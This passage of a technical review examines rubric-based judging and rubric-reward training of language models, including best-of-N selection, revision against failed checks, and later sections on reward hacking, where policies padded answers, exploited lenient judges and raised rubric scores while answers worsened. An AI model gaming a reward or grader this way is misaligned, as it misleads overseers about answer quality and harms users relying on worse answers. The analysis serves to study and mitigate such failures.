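*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 200 medical and 200 scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The policies were Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the judges were GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave each answer a single score from 0 to 100. A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the chosen answer one check at a time.

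The chosen answer beat a single answer in all 32 combinations of policy, judge, subject and number of candidates. The average gain was 7.8 points with 4 candidates and 17.2 with 40. The average candidate was no better than a single answer, so the improvement came from selection. But the judge and the final grader used the same rubric, so the experiment shows that a judge can find answers that meet the listed checks but doesn't test whether those answers are better in other ways.

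Software offers a more independent test, because a program can check the result. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an agent explores a code repository and writes a rubric for the requested fix. A judge then uses the rubric to choose among candidate fixes without running any code. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems with hidden tests, the method scored 54.2% with candidates from Qwen3-Coder-30B and 40.6% with those from Qwen3-32B. It beat the strongest alternative in the comparison by at least 3.5 points.

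Selecting unfinished answers is less reliable. Zhang, Li and colleagues also tried beam search, in which the judge scores partial answers and the policy continues only the highest-scoring ones. On the medical questions, the largest search with the better judge raised Llama's score from 52.2 to 66.0. On the scientific questions, Llama scored 55.1 without search and lower in all six searches. A partial answer fails checks that it might meet later, so the judge has to predict how the answer will end.

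### Putting the rubric in the prompt

A developer can also include the rubric in the policy's prompt. This makes the prompt longer and, if the rubric is task-specific, takes one model call to write the rubric, but it doesn't require a judge.

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding rubrics to the prompt of a model with fixed weights, using questions from HealthBench. A rubric writer produced 9 to 11 weighted criteria for each question. The prompt told the model to draft its usual answer first, then treat the criteria as an optional check that might be incomplete or wrong. A judge scored the answers against the physicians' criteria, which neither the rubric writer nor the model saw during the test.

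The table shows the average share of available points. In the last row, the researchers trained the policy itself and gave it no rubric at test time.

| Policy and prompt | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy, no rubric | 22.5% | 25.9% |
| Fixed policy, rubric from the untrained model | 26.3% | 43.6% |
| Fixed policy, rubric from a trained writer | 27.9% | 44.8% |
| Trained policy, no rubric | 36.6% | 42.3% |

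Most of the benefit came from having a rubric at all. Training the rubric writer added only 1.5 points for the smaller model and 1.3 for the larger one. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once, so differences of that size could be due to chance.

The 18-point jump for Qwen3-8B may also overstate the rubric's benefit. Without a rubric, the same model scored only half as much as Qwen3-4B on FollowBench, a separate test of following instructions, so something in the set-up may have lowered its baseline. Not every model benefited. Qwen3-32B scored 32.1% without a rubric and 31.4% with one.

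*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) reports consistent gains on about 4,000 questions from several fields when the prompt includes criteria for facts and reasoning. A program checked the final answers, so the gains don't depend on a judge. They also stayed about the same size even as training improved the policy. However, a factual criterion can state an intermediate result, which gives the model part of the solution.

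### Revising against failed checks

A weak answer can be revised instead of discarded. A judge marks it against the rubric and returns the failed checks to the policy, which writes a new version. Each round requires a new answer and a new set of verdicts, and the rounds have to run one after another.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, with about ten yes-or-no checks per problem. Each model wrote a first answer and could revise it up to four times, and GPT-4.1 marked each version against the checks. The table shows the share of problems on which an answer met every check.

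| Help given before each revision | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, before revision | 29.5% | 4.7% |
| None | 31.3% | 4.6% |
| The whole checklist, without verdicts | 75.8% | 48.2% |
| The failed checks | 94.7% | 69.7% |

Without help, the models barely improved. The checklist alone accounted for most of the gain, so the main difficulty was identifying what to fix. Naming the failed checks added another 19 to 22 points, perhaps partly because models revising without verdicts could stop early. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached only 30.1% even with the failed checks named. When Lee and colleagues gave models feedback on only half the checks, the models fixed those but made little progress on the rest.

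These scores overstate how much the answers would improve by another standard, because GPT-4.1 used the same checks to choose the feedback and give the final marks. For most problems, language models wrote the checklist from a reference answer, so a failed check can reveal part of the solution.

Zhang, Li and colleagues hid the rubric from the policy. Their judge read the rubric and chose one to three general hints from a list of eight, such as checking factual claims. In a second call without the rubric, the judge turned the hints into specific feedback. One revision using this feedback raised the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. The rubric's share of the gain is unknown because the judge may have supplied knowledge that the policy lacked, and they didn't test feedback from a judge that had never seen the rubric.

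### What the judging costs

Suppose a developer wants to choose among eight answers using a rubric with five dimensions and four checks under each. For each answer, the judge can mark the 20 checks in separate calls, in one call per dimension, or in a single call. For a rough token count, let the question and answer take 1,000 tokens, each check 50, and each verdict with its explanation 100.

| Method | Calls to the judge | Tokens read | Tokens written |
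|---|---|---|---|
| One check per call | 8 × 20 = 160 | 168,000 | 16,000 |
| One dimension per call | 8 × 5 = 40 | 48,000 | 16,000 |
| Whole rubric per call | 8 × 1 = 8 | 16,000 | 16,000 |

Separate calls use more compute mainly because the judge must process the same answer 20 times. The number of tokens written doesn't change, so total compute rises less than twentyfold. Software that stores the processed answer between calls narrows the gap further. Taking five votes multiplies every figure by five, so marking the checks separately would require 800 calls for one prompt.

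Marking the whole rubric at once uses the least compute, but it can make selection less precise. When Zhang, Li and colleagues compared the two extremes, this method reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings. It made the small judge Qwen2.5-3B more lenient, especially on checks in the first part of the list. On Qwen3-1.7B's answers to scientific questions, it raised the share of answer pairs with identical scores from 26% to 64% under that judge, but only from 29% to 36% under GPT-OSS-20B. If several answers tie for first place, the choice among them is arbitrary.

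Judging by dimension is a compromise, but even four checks per call reduced every judge's accuracy on the long coding records that Peng and colleagues studied. A developer could instead score each of the eight answers in a single call, then use a separate call for each check on the best two. That takes 8 + 40 = 48 calls.

Another way to make fewer judge calls is to skip checks that would provide little information. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) use a method from exam statistics to estimate how hard each check is and how well it separates good answers from bad ones. When they judged only the most informative half of the checks while training policies, the results stayed within 0.1 points of those with full judging. In the example, this would reduce 160 calls to 80, but the method needs a trained network to make the estimates.

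### How this compares with training

Unlike a trained policy, which keeps what it has learned, a fixed policy returns to its usual answers as soon as the developer removes the rubric and the judge. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the trained Qwen3-4B, answering without a rubric, scored 8.8 points higher than the fixed model with the best rubric in its prompt. The fixed Qwen3-8B with a rubric scored 2.5 points higher than its trained counterpart, but that comparison is less certain because the 8B baseline is doubtful.

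While the model's weights stay fixed, a developer can change a check, its weight or the number of candidates and use the new version the same day. The developer should test the change first, since even a paraphrase can change verdicts. Retraining is slower. Ding and colleagues' method took 60.5 hours to train Qwen3-8B on eight A100 graphics processors, compared with 33.9 hours for ordinary training with the physicians' fixed rubrics.

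Training becomes more attractive than best-of-eight selection as the number of questions grows. The training run with fixed rubrics scored 16,000 answers, 32 at each of 500 steps. Best-of-eight selection scores that many after 2,000 questions and still needs a judge for every new question. The trained policy can answer without a judge, although the developer also has to pay for the training itself.

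Leaving the weights fixed doesn't prevent reward hacking, because selection can favour answers that exploit the judge. Let an answer's score be its true quality plus the judge's error. The highest-scoring candidate tends to have both high quality and an error in its favour. If the two are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$, the expected share of the winner's lead over the average score that comes from error is

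$$\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

With standard deviations of 10 points for quality and 5 for error, a fifth of the apparent gain is error. The chosen answer is still better on average, and drawing more candidates still helps.

Rare but large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one answer in a hundred contains something that earns top marks regardless of the answer's quality, such as a confident claim to meet every requirement. The chance that at least one candidate contains it is 4% with four candidates and 33% with forty. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes theoretical work that traces over-optimisation to errors among the highest-scoring answers, the ones best-of-N selects. It also reports that judges favour answers from their own model family, even under objective criteria, so a model that chooses among its own answers may be especially likely to overrate them.

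Zhang, Li and colleagues saw no such decline with up to 40 candidates, but their final grader could have missed faults that the rubric doesn't cover. A judge from another model family, using checks that weren't used in the selection, would be more likely to catch them.

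## Does training a model on rubric scores improve its answers?

After training, a model answers without the judge or the rubric, so it has to learn something that carries over to prompts no rubric covered. Published experiments mostly find that training on rubric scores improves a model's answers, but the gains vary widely, and some would have appeared without a rubric.

### One training step

A question in Gunjal and colleagues' medical training set asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer puts the full correction at 780 milliequivalents but recommends giving only about 150 at first, because correcting too fast is dangerous.

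The rubric has seven checks. The two Essential checks are whether the answer applies the right formula and recommends about 150. The three Important checks are whether it explains why the first dose is partial, shows the arithmetic and uses the patient's data. The Optional check is whether it interprets one of the blood values, and the Pitfall check, read here as a requirement, is whether it warns about overcorrection. With the weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 given earlier, the seven checks total 5.3 points.

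At each step, the policy writes 16 answers to a prompt without seeing the rubric. The judge marks each answer against the rubric's checks, and the aggregation rule turns the verdicts into a reward. GRPO then compares each answer's reward with the others in the group. The table shows this calculation for four invented answers, treated as a complete group.

| Answer | Reward | Compared with the group |
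|---|---|---|
| A: meets all seven checks | 5.3/5.3 = 1.00 | +1.56 |
| B: calculates correctly, then recommends the full 780 | 2.7/5.3 = 0.51 | −0.13 |
| C: gives the safe dose, the reason and the warning, but no calculation | 2.6/5.3 = 0.49 | −0.19 |
| D: only restates and interprets the patient's data | 1.0/5.3 = 0.19 | −1.23 |

The optimiser makes A more likely and D much less likely. It applies one number to the whole answer, so the update doesn't show which check the answer failed. The policy can learn a requirement only over many groups in which answers that meet it tend to score higher. Here the update also discourages C slightly more than B, even though B recommends the dangerous dose, because an Essential check is worth less than a fifth of the points.

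### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues built two training sets of about 20,000 prompts each, one in medicine and one in science. They used GPT-4o to write the medical rubrics and o3-mini to write the scientific ones, giving both models a reference answer to each question. The rubrics averaged 7.5 checks. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

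The main baseline was a Likert rating, in which a judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the rubric and gives one rating, did best overall. Compared with the baseline, it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a 7% gain would take a model from 35% of questions correct to about 37.5%.

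The smaller gain, on GPQA-Diamond, is more convincing because the test is multiple choice and scored against known answers. GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training rewards and the final HealthBench marks, so part of the HealthBench improvement may be specific to that judge. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues also found gains on tests with known answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on rubrics derived from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents, and it improved on two mathematics tests and two versions of GPQA.

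In a second experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. All the rubrics in the table used implicit aggregation.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
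| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Gunjal and colleagues write that even the weakest rubric reward significantly surpasses rating against a reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points. Showing the judge a reference answer helped about as much as giving it a rubric written without one. Turning the reference answer into a rubric added another 4.2 points, which is the best estimate here of the rubric format's contribution when the information is the same.

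Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. In a separate comparison, a set-up that appears nearly identical to the 35.9% run scored 37.2%, so there is little reason to think that model-written rubrics beat the physicians'. In that comparison, removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%, removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%, and keeping only the Essential checks lowered it to 34.9%. The policy seems to benefit from more checks but not from the importance labels.

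Explicit aggregation may have done worse than implicit aggregation partly because of how the rubrics describe faults. Gunjal and colleagues give pitfalls a positive weight, assuming they are worded so that an answer meets them by avoiding the fault. But they instructed the rubric writers to begin each pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and the one in the bicarbonate example reads "Does not mention the risks". If nobody reworded such items, the formula rewarded answers for omitting the risks. Under implicit aggregation, the judge has the whole rubric as input and can treat the item as a mistake.

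A fixed general rubric also made a weaker reward than task-specific ones. It had only four equally weighted checks, for correctness, completeness, concision and practical help, so the result may not hold for a more detailed general rubric like Auto-Rubric's. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports the same pattern for an agent that writes research reports. The agent improved more with rubrics from a model trained by reinforcement learning to write them than with human-defined general rubrics or task-specific ones from GPT-5.

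### Weaker judges and weaker rubric writers

A small judge would reduce the compute needed for training. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies using four judges, with and without rubrics, and compared the policies' scores on medical questions.

| Judge during training | With rubric | Rating only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% |
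| Qwen 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% |

The rubric helped with every judge. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that rubrics help smaller judges in particular and make results more consistent across judges. The first claim depends on the 7B judge, which gained 4.7 points, while the next smallest gained only 0.1. The evidence for consistency is also weak, because scores ranged over 2.9 points across judges with rubrics and 3.4 without.

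The model that writes the rubrics can also be small. Without reference answers, training on rubrics from GPT-4o led to a HealthBench score of 34.2%, and training on rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to 31.9%, still 8 points higher than training on the plain rating. However, the policy was no larger than the Qwen model.

### Training on Auto-Rubric's preferences

Xie and colleagues used their hierarchical rubric to label preferences for DPO. A judge using the rubric compared answers to prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the judge's choices. They report results on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval, a similar test in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model.

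Judges in such tests tend to favour long answers with many headings, lists and bold phrases. Style control estimates this advantage and removes it. In its simplest form, it fits

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(q + b\,s)$$

to the judge's choices, where $s$ is the difference in style between the two answers, $b$ is how strongly the judge responds to style, and $q$ is the advantage that remains. The controlled win rate is $\sigma(q)$, the rate expected if both answers had the same style. AlpacaEval's version corrects only for length. The correction can go too far, because a longer answer may be better for containing more.

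| Source of training labels | Arena-Hard | Style-controlled | AlpacaEval | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.3% | 42.8% | 33.5% | 36.2% |
| AI judge | 51.0% | 44.4% | 28.8% | 33.4% |
| Skywork reward model | 55.1% | 50.3% | 44.8% | 41.5% |
| Task-specific checklists | 54.6% | 48.4% | 36.2% | 37.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 54.2% | 57.0% | 42.8% | 42.2% |

On Arena-Hard, the Skywork-labelled model leads without style control but trails the rubric-trained model by 6.7 points with it. Xie and colleagues conclude that training on the rubric made the policy's answers better rather than longer. This is plausible because the rubric rewards concise wording and penalises excessive formatting.

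However, only the last row comes from their own training. They copied the other rows from a 2025 paper by Viswanathan and colleagues, so differences in how the two teams ran the test could affect the comparison. The Auto-Rubric model is the only trained model whose Arena-Hard score rises under style control, which would mean its style had lowered its uncorrected score. But on AlpacaEval, its score falls slightly after the correction, and its lead over the Skywork-labelled model is only 0.7 points.

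The results show that labels made with a 70-pair rubric can train a policy about as well as a reward model can. But it's unclear how much the rubric contributed, because Xie and colleagues didn't train a policy on labels the same judge made without it. They also didn't train one on labels made with a flat version of the rubric.

### Two experiments with small effects

Qian and colleagues compared rubrics from several sources as rewards for Qwen3-4B. They trained it for 186 steps on 3,000 general prompts, using a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and tested it on HealthBench. In the "thinking" setting, the model reasons at length before it answers.

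| Rubrics used for the reward | Thinking | Non-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 38.14 | 34.86 |
| Written in one pass | 38.08 | 34.76 |
| Supplied with the prompts | 38.33 | 34.85 |
| Qworld | 37.64 | 34.95 |
| ARTS-Hybrid | 38.93 | 35.18 |

ARTS-Hybrid scores highest in both settings, but it improves on the untrained model by only 0.79 and 0.32 points. The apparently similar runs by Gunjal and colleagues differed by more than that. The same 7-billion-parameter judge gave both the training rewards and the final scores, which would tend to inflate any gain. Qworld also builds its rubrics as trees, yet the model trained on them did worse than the untrained model in the thinking setting. None of the rewards helped much, possibly because the training prompts were general and the test was medical.

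In their experiment with the Autorubric framework, Rao and Callison-Burch used flat, expert-written rubrics to train a Qwen3-4B model on about 320 prompts with complicated instructions, paying about $12 for the judge, Gemini 3 Flash. They tested ten saved versions of the model on 81 other prompts and reported the best one, from halfway through training. It averaged 0.795, up from 0.756 before training. The number of answers that met every check rose from 21 to 30, while the average length fell by a third, so the model wasn't gaining points by writing more.

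Choosing the best of ten versions inflates the gain of 0.039, which has a standard error of about 0.017. If training had changed nothing and the ten versions' errors were independent, the best version would still appear about 0.026 better than the untrained model. All the versions were tested on the same prompts, so the choice probably inflates the gain by less than that.

When Rao and Callison-Burch generated new answers and had GPT-5.4-mini mark them, the gain fell to 0.023, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 81 prompts. The drop could come from the new answers, the new judge or both. On IFEval, an instruction-following test that a program marks, the policy did at least as well as before training on eight of nine types of instruction, but that improvement could also be chance.

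### What AI developers report

These experiments train small models. For larger released models, Shan and Shao find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on Kimi K2 and Qwen3 (2025) and on GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 (2026). According to their survey, DeepSeek-V4's developers used rubrics for hard-to-verify tasks, to guide both reinforcement-learning data and a reward model that writes out its judgements. GLM-5's developers defined several dimensions for chat and role-play data, including instruction following, creativity and consistency over long dialogues. Shan and Shao don't say whether those dimensions are divided into separate checks, and they note that developers only partially document such practices.

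*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) includes the judging prompt for an earlier DeepSeek reward model. The prompt starts with general evaluation criteria. The judge then adds criteria specific to the query, states their weights and gives an overall score from 1 to 10. Like a hierarchical rubric, this moves from the general to the specific, but the specific criteria need not belong to the general ones, and the judge does the weighing itself.

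The clearest account is of DR Tulu, an open 8-billion-parameter model that searches for sources and writes research reports (*DR Tulu*, 2025). Each question has its own flat list of weighted items, and a judge scores each item 0, 0.5 or 1. The developers revised the lists during training in response to the model's reports.

### Rewards from an evidence tree

In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a model for the same task with rubrics built from a tree. DeepRubric finds the evidence first and then writes a question to fit it, whereas most methods start with a question and infer what a good answer should contain.

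The method starts with a broad topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers. A language model divides the topic into narrower questions and keeps only those that retrieved documents can answer. It repeats this down to three levels, producing a tree of about 55 questions. The model then works back up from the leaves, discarding minor or repeated ones, to write one research question and a rubric. The rubrics average seven checks. About three fifths of the checks require facts from the documents, and the rest concern comparison or reasoning. GPT-5.1 then reviews each question and rubric against the evidence. It revised 91.5% of the pairs and dropped 7.9%, leaving 9,064.

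During training, a judge scores each check from 0 to 4, and a weighted average gives the rubric reward. This makes up half of the total:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{citations}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}.$$

Training raised Qwen3-8B's average score on three tests of research reports from 40.6 to 68.3. Most of the gain came from learning to imitate GPT-5.1's work on 200 questions, which brought the average to 60.8 before any rubric reward was used. Reinforcement learning with rubric rewards added the other 7.5 points.

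DR Tulu, built on the same base model, reached 68.2. Zhu and colleagues used 750 GPU hours for reinforcement learning, about a thirteenth of DR Tulu's 9,700. Part of the reduction came from searching stored documents during training instead of the live web. DeepRubric's model also needed about a seventh as many practice reports, which is a fairer measure than computing time of how much it learned from each report.

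The tree rubrics were also better at detecting false statements. Zhu and colleagues took 750 reports and changed three to five facts in each. The original report did not score higher than the altered version in 46 cases with the tree rubrics, compared with 99 cases with rubrics written from the question and retrieved passages.

### How much of the gain comes from the hierarchy?

Zhu and colleagues' experiment is the most informative of these training experiments on this point because they kept the training questions fixed and replaced only the rubrics. The table shows the average over the three tests after 75 steps.

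| Rubrics used for the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| From the tree, revised by GPT-5.1 | 67.1 |
| From the tree, revised by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.0 |
| From the tree, unrevised | 65.6 |
| From the question alone | 64.8 |
| From the question and retrieved passages | 63.3 |

If every version started from the model that scored 60.8, the full method gained 6.3 points. Rubrics written from the question alone, together with rewards for format, citations and searching, added 4.0 points. Using the tree added 0.8, and revising the rubrics added 1.5. Some of that 1.5 may also come from the tree, because the reviser checked each rubric against the tree's evidence. The tree would then have contributed between 0.8 and 2.3 points.

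Even this may overstate the benefit of the hierarchy. The researchers wrote each question from its tree, so the tree rubric matches what the question was meant to cover, while the other rubrics rely on guesses about it. The tree also involved many more searches. Running a separate search for each question in a flat list of narrow questions might have found the same facts.

ARTS-Hybrid and DeepRubric compute the reward from the final checks alone, so the tree can help only by leading the writer to better checks. ARTS-Hybrid outscored one-pass rubrics by 0.4 to 0.9 points, a margin that includes the effects of its filtering and calibration. Auto-Rubric does give its judge the headings, but the judge was nearly as accurate with the flat list, so the two versions would probably produce similar training labels.

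Gunjal and colleagues obtained their gains with flat rubrics, so rubric training can work without a hierarchy. On present evidence, building a rubric as a tree may improve results by a point or two, and headings haven't been shown to affect training. But none of these experiments used a scoring rule, such as the conjunctive one, in which the grouping changes the reward.

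## Why can scores rise while answers get worse, and does grouping checks help?

A policy can learn to earn a higher rubric score without writing better answers, which is called reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes. The judge may pass checks that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something that matters. A better judge would help only with the first problem. Later work adds a third cause, the rule that adds up the verdicts, which grouping checks under dimensions could affect.

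### When the judge passes too much

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on task-specific rubrics for medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers but was not used in training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical checks and 76% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of each.

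Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the checks for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. Let $N_j^{(t)}$ be 1 if the training judge passes check $j$ at checkpoint $t$ but failed it at the previous one. Let $J_j^{(t)}$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it at $t$. Summing over the checks for 300 test prompts,

$$\text{exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, N_j^{(t)} J_j^{(t)}}{\sum_j w_j\, N_j^{(t)}}.$$

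If the policy gains credit for 100 equally weighted checks and the whole panel rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The exploitation rate can rise without answers getting worse, because it also rises if genuine gains run out while false ones continue. HealthBench scores give clearer evidence. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the medical policy improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, it reached 31.9% and finished at 31.6%. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same rise in exploitation rate when trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

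Some of the 15 to 21% may be errors by the panel. On a separate set of checks that human experts had marked, the panel's members matched the experts about as well as GPT-OSS-120B did.

GPT-5.4 described what went wrong in each of 53,447 false credits, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into three types:

- In 36% of cases, the check had several requirements and the judge passed an answer that met only some of them.
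- In 35%, the judge inferred something the answer didn't state, such as the reason for a recommendation.
- In 29%, the judge accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

As a judge, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and changed little during training. A stronger judge apparently makes the same kinds of mistakes less often.

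Checking every version of a policy with three strong judges is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then measure how much less probable those answers are under the same policy without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, R)\big],$$

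where $\ell$ is the mean log-probability per token. As the policy learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks, $\Delta$ rises towards zero. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it, so it gave no reason to stop earlier.

### What the rubric leaves out

In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 86% of prompts when it applied the rubric, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78%. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The overall rating fell by 1.02. The answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

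Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' content explains why scores rose while answers got worse. About 90% of the weight was on things an answer should contain, and only 9% on correctness or things to avoid. During training, the share of the first kind of criterion that the policy met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of the second kind fell from 52% to 50%. A rubric can list the facts that belong in an answer, but not every false or irrelevant statement that someone might add. This evidence is correlational because the researchers didn't train a policy on rubrics with a different balance.

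The judges without the rubric were still told to rate five qualities, including conciseness, and to rank a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. These instructions amount to a brief general rubric that disfavors long answers. The disagreement was also smaller on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight is on correctness or things to avoid. There, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and without the rubric the panel preferred the untrained model in 57% of the comparisons that neither judging method scored as a tie.

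### When the sum rewards padding

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the combination of rising scores and worsening answers to the additive rule. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and tested it in two ways, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the grader for both. The rubric score uses HealthBench's checks for each conversation. The other measure, which they call appropriateness, uses the physicians' consensus criteria from the same benchmark. One criterion is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

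Additive training raised the rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness fell by 20 points in the first 50 steps. After training, the policy's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

The size of the drop depends on which model judges the answers. It is 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro but 8 with Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge. GPT-5.6-luna gives lower scores throughout, and they fall from 33.7 to 14.4. Scores fall with all three judges, so a single judge's preferences are unlikely to explain the result.

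The researchers also looked for the cause before training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts in ways that resemble what trained policies do, then measured how the reward changed. The table gives the changes in points out of 100. "Grouped" keeps the original wording of the checks but tells the judge that all the checks in a group must hold. ProRubric is the researchers' own method.

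| Edit | Additive | Grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Meet a check in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +3.3 |
| Recommend an unnecessary, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the additive rule, deleting the most important advice lowers the score by less than a point, while mentioning one more item raises it by seven. If the effects add, an answer with both changes gains about six points. The paraphrases change the score by about one point without changing the content, so a difference of that size means little.

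### Why fixed answers hide the problem

When Qian and colleagues changed how they combined the verdicts on fixed answers, accuracy changed by less than two points. Such a change could still have a large effect in training, because a fixed set may contain few answers that the two rules score differently. If 2% of the answers omit the key advice but are full of extra detail, a rule that overrates such answers can change accuracy by about two points at most.

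Whenever one of those answers appears in a GRPO group and scores above the group average, the optimiser makes similar answers more likely. Suppose each step multiplies the odds of a padded answer by 1.2. After 30 steps, its share grows from 2% to 83%. Real training is less regular, but the share can grow in the same way. A test on fixed answers measures a rule's average error, but training increases the share of the answers that the rule overrates most. The edit test is more informative because it creates such answers.

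### ProRubric: credit for complete dimensions

ProRubric uses a language model to sort a prompt's checks into two to five dimensions before training. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it grouped 32 checks into four dimensions: recognising an emergency, possible causes, expected examinations and clear communication. The model rewrites each group as a short description, and the dimension's weight, $W_d$, is the sum of its checks' weights.

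The method is based on the all-or-nothing conjunctive rule described earlier, which changes what the policy gains from learning any one check. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy meets check $i$, and assume that the checks are independent. The gain in expected reward for each unit of increase in $p_i$ is

$$\text{additive: } \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad\qquad \text{conjunctive: } \frac{W_d}{\sum_{d'} W_{d'}} \prod_{j \in d,\; j \neq i} p_j.$$

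If a dimension has five equal checks and carries 10 of a rubric's 22 points, each check is always worth 2/22, or 0.09, under the additive rule. Under the conjunctive rule, a check's value depends on how often the policy meets the other four. If it meets each of them half the time, the fifth is worth only 10/22 × 0.5⁴, or 0.03. If it meets each of them 95% of the time, the fifth is worth 0.37. The policy therefore gains little from meeting isolated checks and a lot from completing a dimension, but it gets almost no learning signal if it rarely meets any of the checks.

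Each description ends with a failure clause, which names something that makes the answer fail the dimension regardless of what else it contains. In the car accident example, an answer fails the emergency dimension if it presents the situation as non-urgent. These clauses can add requirements that the original checks lacked, so ProRubric changes the rubric's content as well as the aggregation rule. The clauses probably explain why recommending an unnecessary test lowers the score by 5.8 points under ProRubric but by only 1.4 when the original checks are grouped.

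The next table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three training runs for each reward.

| Reward | Rubric score | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Additive | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Additive, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Grouped, original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric, no failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric, partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |
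| ProRubric, a single dimension | 33.5 | 36.9 |
| One overall rating, flat list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

ProRubric does better than additive training on both measures, and it leads on appropriateness by at least 7.7 points in every pair of runs. Grouping the checks without rewriting them recovers 8.9 of the 28.1 points that additive training loses, so the scoring method evidently matters. Halving the length limit makes the answers 42% shorter but barely improves appropriateness, which suggests length alone isn't the problem.

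ProRubric's appropriateness score is still 17 points below the untrained model's. The researchers describe this as a trade-off, because the untrained model's cautious answers miss most of the HealthBench checks. Developers can change this balance by penalising the policy for moving away from the original model. With a moderate penalty, ProRubric scored 30.5 on the rubric and 48.0 on appropriateness.

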